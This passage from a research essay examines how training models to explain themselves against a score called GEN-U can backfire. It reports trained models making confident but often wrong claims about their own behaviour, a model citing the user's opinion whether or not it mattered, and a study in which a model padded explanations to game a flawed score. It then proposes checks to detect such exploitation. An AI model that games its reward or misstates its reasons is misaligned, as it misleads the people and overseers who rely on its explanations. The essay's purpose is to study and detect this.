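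Five reader models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted whether further edits would change a model's behavior. The untrained models' explanations didn't help any reader. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and these were often wrong.

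Another test shows how this can happen. The 8-billion-parameter model judged personal disputes after the user gave an opinion, then explained its verdict. Before training, it almost never cited the user's opinion as a cause. After training, it did so in 84% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 82% of cases where it hadn't. The model had learned to give the kind of cause found in good reports, but not to tell when that cause applied.

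The same explanations can help one reader and harm another. Suppose they point to the right prediction 65% of the time and readers always follow them. A reader who would have been right 55% of the time without them gains 10 percentage points, while one who would have been right 80% of the time loses 15. Real readers don't follow every explanation, but they find it hard to ignore a specific claim with a percentage.

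This is a reason for caution when training with GEN-U. Its original readers were small and weak, so training against them could reward confident guesses that harm better-informed people. But the evidence has limits. Karvonen and colleagues note that strong readers had less room to improve and that an explanation can be correct without covering the particular edit in the test. Training did help when they checked only whether explanations named a single known cause, though the same AI pipeline had produced both the training data and that test.

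### How a model could exploit GEN-U

It is usually hard to prove that a model has exploited its reward, because nobody knows the true quality of each text. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided this problem by using a task where a program could calculate that quality exactly. A model explained why a set of written rules allowed or blocked an action, and the program could identify which features of the case had determined the decision. The researchers trained the model on flawed scores while tracking the true scores.

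One flawed score measured whether an explanation named enough features to determine the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. Training a model on that score raised it to 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.87. The damage from the flawed score appeared in all ten repeated experiments, though its size varied a lot.

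GEN-U has no direct penalty for padding either. A model could add many facts in case some of them answer a follow-up, which would make the rationale tiring for a person to read. It could also learn which facts GPT-3's follow-ups tend to cover, or which phrases make the reader models more likely to answer yes.

Another flawed score in the same study checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision. The model already did this nearly every time, so in 137 of 150 training steps all its attempts got the same reward and it learned nothing from them. GEN-U would have this problem with a current reader model, because almost every rationale would go into the bin for 0 and the model in training would have few examples of anything better.

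#### Checks that would detect it

Researchers can look for some of these faults before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote test explanations of known quality, including padded and irrelevant ones, and counted how often each score rated the worse of two explanations higher. This happened 21% of the time with the score that led to padding and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with the one that checked only the decision. For GEN-U, the test texts could include a good rationale, the same rationale with ten extra facts, one that only states the answer, and one with a false but convincing fact.

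During training, different checks detect different kinds of exploitation. The table shows the pattern to expect if GEN-U rises on the training readers and the existing follow-ups:

| Why GEN-U rose | Other reader models | New kinds of follow-up | People on the original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rationales are more helpful | better | better | better |
| They exploit one reader's quirks | no better | better | no better |
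| They exploit the set of follow-ups | better | no better | no better |
| They exploit habits that language models share | better | better | no better |

The other readers should include weak and strong models from different families, since weak readers alone would have missed the harm that Karvonen and colleagues found. At least one should play no part in training or in deciding when to stop. People, or a different model with a different prompt, should write the new follow-ups. Joshi and colleagues tested T5-Large on new original questions, so it couldn't have succeeded just by memorizing the training questions. But GPT-3 had written all the follow-ups from the same instructions and examples, so any patterns the follow-ups shared would have remained in the test.

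Looking separately at the answers that improved also helps. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for models whose answers had to meet a list of criteria. In a medical task with a weak judge, a panel of stronger judges rejected about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end. With GEN-U, researchers could take the follow-ups that the training reader newly gets right and measure the share that people also newly get right. If that share falls as training continues, the model is increasingly improving the score without helping people.

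Only a test with people can rule out the last row of the table, and it has to be large enough. If researchers treated the samples as independent, they would need about 2,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.9-point fall in the share of not-useful rationales, as in the T5-Large experiment. A paired comparison would need about 1,000 if a fifth of the questions moved into or out of that category.

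They should also test people at several points during training. In the invented example at the start, testing only before the first round and after the fifth would show that the share of helpful rationales had risen from 20% to 46%. It would not show that the share had reached 62% after the second round and fallen ever since.
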